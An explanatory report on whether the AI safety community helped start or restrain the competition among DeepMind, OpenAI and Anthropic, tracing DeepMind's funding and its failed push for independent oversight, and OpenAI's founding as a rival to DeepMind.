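# Did the AI safety community start the AI race or restrain it?

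## The claim and the people it concerns

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. People who feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might end in catastrophe helped found or gave early money to all three, and many of these people knew one another. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One view is that these people created the competition they feared. Another is that the competition was coming anyway, and that they made it more careful.

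On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the charge briefly and as praise. He wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable discussion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

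Altman is a better witness to why OpenAI was started than to how DeepMind was funded. However, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) gives a similar account of DeepMind: Yudkowsky inspired one of its founders and helped connect it with the investor Peter Thiel. The tone of Altman's post also calls for some caution, because he added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a press article that survives as a blog post, suggests this might be trolling, since Yudkowsky had described crying alone at night after OpenAI's founding.

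The physicist Michael Nielsen made a broader claim, about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, relayed it in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Nielsen thought that the movement's concern about AI risk had caused the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI in general, and that this was one of the movement's biggest effects. Berger would not vouch for the claim, or say that the effect was clearly bad if real. He raised it as an example of how well-meant warnings can backfire, and said he had not seen effective altruists address it much. The claim is imprecise, because effective altruism was barely a year old when DeepMind began in 2010. It is more accurate if "the movement" includes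 the older circle around Yudkowsky.

The most detailed recent version of the claim comes from Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, helped all three labs "push hard on the path to AGI under the banner of safety". They had planned to advance safety faster than capability, but Ngo thinks they mostly did the reverse.

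In the comments under an earlier post in Ngo's series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), one reader granted that safety-minded people had sped AI up but still argued that Anthropic's existence is good for the world. The reader's reasons were that the company that would otherwise have taken its place would have done less good safety research, and that a lab that fears an AI takeover will probably support efforts to pause. Ngo was unpersuaded, and imagined Anthropic's staff deciding that it would be too harmful to the world for people as altruistic as themselves to lose ground.

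### The safety community

In this report, "the safety community" means the network of researchers, writers, funders and organisations that has treated advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe since the 2000s. *Timeline of AI safety* gives the dates of most of its main institutions.

- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, at first meant to create a "friendly" self-improving AI. It later turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
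- LessWrong is a web forum that grew from Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. The rationalist community, the part of the safety community closest to Yudkowsky, formed around it.
- The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider public.
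- The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014 and tried to bring worried outsiders and working AI researchers together. Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of its founders, recalls in the podcast episode *The Scouts* that the two sides' conversation was "completely dysfunctional" before a meeting he organised in 2015.
- Effective altruism supplied money and staff. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities.
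- Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.

Before Open Philanthropy arrived, the main donors were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists now work at the three labs. In September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking the movement for roughly the opposite offence, spreading fears that could slow American AI down.

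The people and institutions involved had different plans. The 2017 grants went to both MIRI and OpenAI, whose launch had driven MIRI's founder to despair. Several commenters on *What just happened?* objected to the phrase "alignment community" for similar reasons, and one asked whether blaming a community helps anyone learn from what happened. Another said that MIRI's research had not made matters much worse, but that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI arguably had. The claim that "the safety community started OpenAI" may therefore be true of some members and false of others.

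### Members and borrowers

The community's central members are easy to identify. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tallinn belong on any definition. So does Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who by Ngo's account was an early LessWrong participant and gave talks warning about AGI before the company existed. Yann LeCun, who co-founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, is plainly outside. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, uses him as the example of a leading researcher whom the community never convinced. The centre has also moved. In a separate forum comment, Ngo described Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism, which would put a frontier lab in the middle of the movement.

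Elon Musk is hard to classify because he shared the AI safety community's worry and gave it money, but did not follow its advice. He spoke publicly about the danger, and *Timeline of AI safety* counts him among the field's key funders between 2013 and 2022. He also helped found OpenAI as a competitor to Google, and by early 2023 he was planning another company to compete with OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI 2*, called this "the worst possible thing" and asked anyone who could reach Musk to stop him. Musk went ahead and founded xAI.

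Altman is even harder to place, because he had so little connection to the community. According to Smoking Robot, Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met. Any influence Yudkowsky had on OpenAI's founding therefore probably came through his writing and other people. Altman kept using the community's arguments, though. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing the "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could make later progress dangerously sudden. Ngo then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that stock, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. This is one former employee's interpretation, and people can sincerely hold inconsistent views. But it shows why a founder's use of safety arguments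 is weak evidence that he belongs to the community.

Musk, then, was a member of the community as a donor and a borrower of its arguments as a founder, while Altman was mostly a borrower. The difference matters because an essay can persuade a stranger that AGI is possible and enormously important, but restraining that person later takes something more, perhaps colleagues who would object or a funder who might leave. The community could therefore help borrowers start a lab and have little say in how it behaved.

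### Two claims that can both be true

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. A lab with no rivals can move quickly without racing, and two labs can compete for customers without taking less care over safety.

The seeding claim is that the safety community caused more labs to compete, or caused them to compete sooner. The obvious routes are money, staff and introductions, but the argument for worrying about AI may also have contributed. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Yudkowsky writing in 2008 of a possible "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first reaches some threshold of intelligence. A reader who accepts this and distrusts whoever is ahead has a reason to start a lab. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, pointed out under *What just happened?*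 that MIRI itself had for years planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. Ngo questioned whether that was still the plan in 2016, and argued that the plan would at least fail gracefully, because solving the theory came first.

The softening claim is that shared norms and ties made the resulting labs compete more carefully than they otherwise would have. Critics concede some of this. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting weaker versions of Anthropic's safety rules, but counts the effort as a failure overall because xAI did not follow.

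Both claims can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without the safety community there would have been two labs, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Now suppose the community added a third lab but also made all three more careful, so that each has a 6% chance. The total is 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%. The community has then both seeded and softened the race, and the world is a little safer. If the extra care had lowered each lab's chance only to 8%, the total would be about 22%, and the community would have made the world less safe.

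The sum leaves out time, which many supporters of the seeding claim consider the main loss. One commenter under *What just happened?* thought that something like today's language models would have appeared eventually, but still wished they had come later, because some safety research has to be done in sequence and takes years. Both claims could also be wrong. Ambitious people might have founded much the same labs without any help, and the talk of safety might have done little to change what they did.

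The seeding claim also leaves open whether anyone did wrong. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He objects instead that a group that achieves the opposite of its stated aim should not expect people to trust it with power.

### Three questions for each episode

Whether the episode is the founding of a lab or the release of a product, the same three questions help to tell these possibilities apart:

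1. Did the safety community supply something decisive, such as money, people, ideas or introductions?
2. Would someone else have supplied it soon?
3. Did the resulting lab behave differently because of its ties?

Dates can settle much of the question of what the community supplied. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant came in 2017, two years after OpenAI's launch, so it cannot have caused the launch, though it may have helped the company grow or improved its standing among safety researchers. The influence of ideas is harder to trace than that of grants. The main evidence is what founders say motivated them, and they may have reasons to flatter or needle others.

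The size of the community's contribution depends largely on how soon someone else would have stepped in if a given person, grant or company had been absent. The contribution is small if a replacement investor would have turned up six months later, and very large if it would have taken ten years. For the contribution to be small, the replacement also has to come from outside the community. Ngo suspects that the ChatGPT team expected somebody else to release such a product if OpenAI did not, and observes that this would most likely have been another group of safety-motivated researchers telling themselves the same thing. In a case like that, the community as a whole may have made the difference even though no single lab did.

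Ngo distrusts this style of reasoning because the past could have gone so many ways that people can choose the one that excuses them. But the charge against the community also needs a counterfactual. One commenter under *What just happened?* asked what the balance between safety and capability would look like if there had been no public attempt at alignment research, and nobody can call the community's effect harmful without some answer to that. The sensible response to Ngo's warning is to prefer specific evidence, such as a named rival with a research plan or an investor who had made an offer, to a general feeling that it was all inevitable.

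A lab's conduct is also hard to interpret. A lab may test its models carefully because its founders fear catastrophe, or because its lawyers and customers insist. The useful comparison is with labs that faced the same pressures but had weaker ties to the community. Ties can also make a lab less careful if friends outside it avoid criticising it. Ngo recalls downvoting a forum post about the community's reluctance to criticise AGI companies, probably out of fear that the post would alienate OpenAI.

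## DeepMind's founding and its search for safety guarantees

DeepMind is the oldest of the three labs. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer from London, founded it on 15 November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its mission, according to Hodson's 2019 magazine profile *DeepMind and Google*, was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in January 2014.

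### How Legg and Hassabis met

Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was the founder with the closest ties to the safety community. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was about theoretical models of extremely capable machines, and he had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute. He and Hassabis met at University College London around the time of a 2009 lecture in which Legg warned about the dangers of AI.

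Legg kept giving such warnings after DeepMind was founded. In a 2011 interview, he gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2028. Asked how likely humanity was to die out within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Legg defended helping to build AGI despite this belief by arguing that researchers faced a chicken-and-egg problem. They did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he thought any abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky until they understood it better. One reader of the interview objected that people can study a design and check that it is safe without trying to build it. Much of the case for founding an AGI company for the sake of safety depends on who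 is right, because if theory alone can make substantial progress on safety, the company mainly brings the danger closer.

Legg also saw the risk that the seeding claim describes. He thought awareness of AI risk was too low, but called greater awareness a double-edged sword, because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

Hassabis came to AGI by another route. Hodson reports that in 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. A Cambridge friend recalled that at about 20 he decided what he needed in place before working on AI. He ran a games studio, which the friend thought was mainly for the managerial experience, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain handles concepts and memory. The safety community therefore cannot have given him the ambition. Sebastian Mallaby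 writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his history of DeepMind, that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd".

### The introduction to Thiel

But he needed that crowd's investors. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, which Peter Thiel funded. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was a pretext for a minute with Thiel. In the talk, Hassabis argued that AI researchers should copy the brain's general methods of processing information, not its physical wiring. His opening slide showed the name DeepMind in public for the first time.

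Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a summary of Mallaby's history. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), agrees, so Altman's remark about DeepMind's funding seems correct, at least for the first round.

DeepMind raised £2 million in that round, and Hodson puts Thiel's share at £1.4 million, or 70%. The money came through Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. Two other investors with ties to the safety community came in later, and people sometimes exaggerate their part:

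- Jaan Tallinn has corrected the claim that he and Thiel funded DeepMind from the start. His fund skipped the first round, invested in the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the $600 million that Hodson gives as the sale price, that stake would have been worth about $6 million.
- Elon Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and then invested $5 million, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which says he wanted to monitor what the company was doing.

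Tallinn was already warning in August 2011 that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out, according to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post about his talk at a conference in Copenhagen. He had no doubt that people would create such an AI in the near future. He has since described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

Thiel, by contrast, did not share the Singularity Institute's main worry, although he was one of its main donors. Hodson reports that at the 2009 summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the moment when machines begin to improve themselves explosively, would take too long to arrive. The richest member of the audience that the safety community had gathered for the idea of AGI therefore wanted AGI sooner.

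### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

Mallaby's account of Thiel's motives can support either side. Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, which suggests that he had an ordinary investor's reasons and that Yudkowsky's warnings had little to do with his decision. But if the bet was so contrarian, there cannot have been many other investors willing to put up most of the first round. Hassabis spent a year trying to get into one conference, which also suggests that he had few alternatives.

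The strongest evidence that a replacement would have appeared comes from late 2012, when Thiel stopped investing because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. "Too mainstream" is an odd description of AGI research in 2012, but the price is better evidence because it means other people were willing to pay more. DeepMind had shown the public very little by then, so it probably did not cause much of this growing interest by itself.

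A reasonable guess is that without the introduction DeepMind would have started up to two or three years later, or on time with less money. Hassabis was determined, had already run a company, and had sought Thiel out, so he might have found another way to reach him. But a DeepMind founded two years later, in 2012, might have had much less to sell in 2014, and the rivalry that followed the sale could have taken another form.

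Legg, a co-founder, would have been harder to replace than Thiel's money. Without him, Hassabis would have had to find another scientist who took AGI seriously when few did. But Legg was doing his own work on machine intelligence, and he might have entered the field even if the Singularity Institute had never existed.

### The plan for a single team

Hassabis did share one idea with the safety community, that AGI would be safest if only one group built it. Mallaby describes him imagining elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on creating superintelligence safely. The models were the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*, where a gifted boy trains to save humanity.

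A team that is two years ahead of everyone else when it gets close to AGI can stop, spend most of those two years testing the system, and still be first. If its lead is only two months, the same pause lets a less careful rival overtake it, and its leaders may decide that the responsible thing is to keep going. A single team has no rival to worry about, so the plan should count as an attempt to avoid a race, even though it involved building AGI.

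The plan to get far ahead and then slow down had two serious weaknesses. The team would have to move fast for years before it could slow down without losing its lead, and its successes would show others how much there was to gain. Other powerful people would also have to trust the team, or they might start projects of their own. Recruiting the best researchers could not fix a lack of trust and might make it worse.

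By 2026 Hassabis was describing roughly the opposite of what he had planned. At a Stanford event that June, he spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He called for regulation quick enough to keep up.

### The sale to Google

According to Mallaby, Musk boasted about his investment in DeepMind to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and may have accidentally prompted Google's interest in buying it. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned Facebook down after talking to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and concluding that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

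Google won mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk would have had to raise the money, and he probably could not have done so without Thiel's support.

The accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby describes funding constraints that grew uncomfortable and a founder who disliked the time fundraising took. Perhaps DeepMind could have survived alone but could not have bought the computers it wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that a lab can raise enormous sums without selling itself outright, though they did so when investors were far keener on AI.

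The founders asked for terms that were unusual for a start-up, including that DeepMind stay in London and operate as a separate entity. Hassabis said after the sale that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. A contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson revealed in 2019, gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work.

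This is good evidence for the softening claim as far as the founders' intentions go, but weaker evidence about what would have happened in a dispute. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the board's members were secret, although another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. The wording also seems to leave a large gap. If the board's power covers AGI, somebody has to decide when a system qualifies, and a company could build and sell many powerful systems before anyone agreed that one of them was AGI.

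### Project Mario

The founders do not seem to have thought the contract was enough. From 2015 they tried to win oversight that Google could not overrule, in a campaign called Project Mario. Suleyman had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

DeepMind's first attempt to secure safety guarantees relied on prominent outsiders. Its safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in August 2015. By Mallaby's account, two of the guests, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, used what they heard there to help start OpenAI. Independent overseers need to know a lab's plans, but the people rich and well-informed enough to be useful in that role could also fund a competitor.

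The founders next sought independence through the company's legal structure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had been talking to staff about greater autonomy since 2015. They had proposed a partial spin-out and considered a legal form used by non-profit groups, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Staff drafted ethical rules for the separated company. Google ended the talks in spring 2021. The proposal reportedly made no financial sense for Alphabet, Google's parent company, given how much it had already spent. Hassabis told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, nearly the opposite of what the founders had wanted.

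A smaller experiment had already shown the limits of outside oversight. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which worked with British hospitals, and appointed an Independent Review Panel of outsiders to oversee it. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and absorbed most of DeepMind's. The panel had no power to prevent the reorganisation and was disbanded.

Money explains much of the pattern. DeepMind's bargaining position was strongest before the sale, when several rich bidders wanted it. Afterwards it had one shareholder and large bills. Hodson reports that in 2017 it lost £282 million, spent £200 million on staff, and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not easily take the computers or the staff with them.

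Still, DeepMind had a good deal of freedom in practice for some years. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much, and thought Hassabis had real power because his researchers were loyal to him and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. But DeepMind never obtained a guarantee that would protect this freedom once Google had a strong reason to take it back. In April 2023, as Google hurried to compete with ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

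### Hassabis steps back in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. He and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture because AGI felt close, and Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate its AI work. Neither man mentioned an ethics board or the 2014 agreement.

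Staff and management described the change differently. Three engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that power was moving from London to California, and that the lab lost some independence by not having its own chief executive. One called it a "small step" in an existing trend. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers were anonymous and some of the staff were already unhappy, so their view may be too gloomy. But the new reporting line does run directly to Pichai.

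The restriction on military work had already ended too. In 2018, after protests over a defence contract, Google published its own pledge not to build AI for weapons. Nolan reports that it removed the wording in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, spent months arguing against the deal inside the company and resigned in June.

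Other London staff began trying to form a union in May, the first formal attempt at any frontier lab. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. The loyalty that had once given Hassabis leverage was also weakening. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with him for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic that June.

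## OpenAI's founding as a rival to DeepMind

OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, almost two years after Google bought DeepMind. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who was then running Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage startups. Its backers pledged $1 billion. Musk eventually gave about $38 million, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). He later sued Altman and OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' private messages public. These messages are a better guide to why OpenAI began than the founders' later statements, although the two sides chose which ones to put in evidence.

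### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", hire many of the 50 best researchers, and let a non-profit hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange.

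Even if Altman was right that nobody can stop AI, a second lab does not necessarily make it safer. A new competitor shortens the leader's lead, and Hassabis was counting on a long lead so that DeepMind could slow down near the end. Altman's argument works only if a Google win would have been bad enough to outweigh the harm of a shorter lead, and he gave no reason in the email to think so.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a more detailed plan, which Hayden Field summarises in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought the safest version of the future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. Five others would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the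 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so Altman had the safety community's largest donor in mind from the start. It is unclear whether Moskovitz knew this.

Altman also had a letter ready that called for AI regulation. He now proposed to hold it back until the lab was under way, and then release it with a note about how the work had made him think about what limits the world needed. A few months' delay probably changed nothing in Washington, but it shows that he thought starting the lab was more urgent than calling for regulation.

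Still, the founders thought seriously about safety before they had a company. In October Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In a November email, which OpenAI has published in its own timeline of the dispute, he planned to write into the bylaws that the board must consent to the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and to mention this in researchers' contracts. Sebastian Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that the early talks between Musk and Altman were all about being safer than DeepMind, which he called "a competitive safety thing".

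The competitive motive grew as the launch approached. Musk first suggested the name "Freemind" to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Greg Brockman, who was recruiting staff and is now OpenAI's president, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning. The same day, Musk told him that a $100 million budget would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not.

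On launch day, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the new lab. He said DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference. OpenAI acted on this secondhand report the day after the launch, raising each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asking for a personal promise to ignore other offers. The two labs were therefore bidding for the same people before OpenAI had published any research.

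### Larry Page and the SpaceX meeting

Musk has traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Larry Page of Google, once a close friend whose house he used to stay at. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later said this was the last straw. At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that the exchange was part of why he started OpenAI.

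If the party was in July 2015, the quarrel cannot have inspired OpenAI, because Musk had agreed to Altman's plan in June. But Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, which would make it a possible cause. The earlier date also fits what Musk did next. According to the extract published in Time, he heard at the end of 2013 that Google wanted to buy DeepMind, and spent an hour on a Skype call to Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said. Musk and Page may well have had the argument more than once.

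After Google bought DeepMind, Page agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met only once, at SpaceX, and those attending included Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt. Mallaby accuses Musk of double-crossing Hassabis by using what he heard there to help start OpenAI.

Mallaby dates the meeting to August 2015. Altman had sent his first email almost three months earlier, and Musk had already agreed to the detailed plan, so the idea for OpenAI did not come from the meeting. But the dates also make Musk's presence look worse, because he would have sat on a body overseeing DeepMind, and heard its plans, weeks after agreeing to help set up its rival.

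The August date may also be wrong. Isaacson describes the meeting before he gets to the spring of 2015, and if he is following the order of events, Musk already knew DeepMind's plans when Altman wrote to him. Even so, Altman made the first known proposal, and Musk's reply gave little sign that he had a plan of his own. The meeting more plausibly strengthened his resolve. By October, Altman was discussing a $100 million commitment with Musk, who insisted on settling the governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

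Musk personally recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, as OpenAI's chief scientist. He recalled working hard to get Sutskever and seeing OpenAI as a counterweight to Google's power (Fortune, 2023). Page felt betrayed, and an earlier Fortune (2023) article on Isaacson's book reports that he and Musk no longer speak.

### Many AIs or one

The founders argued publicly that many AIs would be safer than one. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that there were two schools of thought, but that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether an open lab would be handing its work to Dr. Evil. Altman answered that many AIs would restrain a bad actor, just as the good majority of people together contain the few who are not. He said that if there were only one AI, a billion times more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.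 He also said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with one of the most popular blogs in the rationalist community, published a long objection, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, since anyone who could control the first superintelligence would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead he could use for safety work. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the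 pace.

How much this matters depends on whether AI would improve gradually or make a "hard takeoff", going from the level of a cow to far beyond humans in perhaps a month, and on whether powerful AIs would be hard to control. Nobody knew either answer in 2015. Alexander granted that openness would help prevent a monopoly if progress was slow and control was easy. But he did not find monopoly very frightening, because governments break up companies that grow too strong, and even Page running the world seemed to him a much smaller disaster than human extinction.

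Musk would probably have disputed that last comparison. If Page did not mind machines replacing people, then an AI built on his orders would not protect against extinction, and he was closer to Dr. Amoral. But Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, was worried about the same danger as Musk, which weakens Musk's position. Much of the case for a second lab depended on whether Page or Hassabis would have final control over DeepMind, and DeepMind's later failure to win independence from Google lends Musk's view some support.

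In the founders' defense, Alexander also reported that people in the field had given him the impression that competition was already heating up, with several careless teams moving faster than anyone had expected. He wondered whether the founders had seen this and started OpenAI in desperation. His informants were anonymous, but OpenAI was only days old, so it cannot have caused the competition they described.

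Hassabis made a similar objection in private. The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* attributes to him a message that Musk forwarded to colleagues on 2 January 2016. Hassabis wrote that publishing AI research was not a complete solution to the safety problem and might well increase the danger, and he recommended Alexander's essay.

Sutskever replied within the hour and conceded most of the point, in an email that Musk answered with "Yup." Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

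This was a sensible answer to Alexander, but it contradicted much of what Altman had told Levy a few weeks before. If OpenAI kept its most powerful methods to itself, a handful of labs would have control even if the public got the products. Secrecy also did nothing about the other drawback of a second lab, the shorter lead. Brockman did plan to be more candid in public that March, by telling a magazine's fact-checker that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term.

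Besides safety, OpenAI had a competitive reason to become less open, and it would have stopped publishing even if it had cared only about winning. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's company Tesla, warned Musk that a lab too poor to compete with Google might be making things worse by publishing, because Google could copy its advances for free and apply them at a larger scale.

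### The fear of one man

Musk's unease about Hassabis began early in their acquaintance. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay that circulated in the rationalist community, quotes a magazine account of Hassabis's visit to SpaceX. Musk said people needed a colony on Mars in case AI turned on them, and Hassabis, amused, replied that the AI would follow them there.

By February 2016 Musk was telling Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in six to nine months, and to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. In another message that year, after an "extremely alarming" dinner with Hassabis, he wrote that DeepMind was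 playing the Super Bowl and OpenAI the Puppy Bowl, a TV show in which puppies play on a model football field. In December he suggested that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, since the "sense of urgency is not as high".

Musk was racing DeepMind. He wanted OpenAI to move faster, almost always because of what DeepMind might do. There is much less evidence in the messages that anyone cut back on safety work to gain speed. In January 2018, when OpenAI was considering selling a cryptocurrency to the public to raise money, Altman told Musk that the safety team had a lot of concerns about unintended effects. Musk opposed the sale because OpenAI would lose its credibility, and the company dropped the idea.

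The evidence against Hassabis himself was weak. According to Mallaby, Musk called him an evil genius partly because he had once worked on a computer game named *Evil Genius*. Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, passed on a rumour from Altman and another friend that some of Hassabis's colleagues met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought he was reading their messages.

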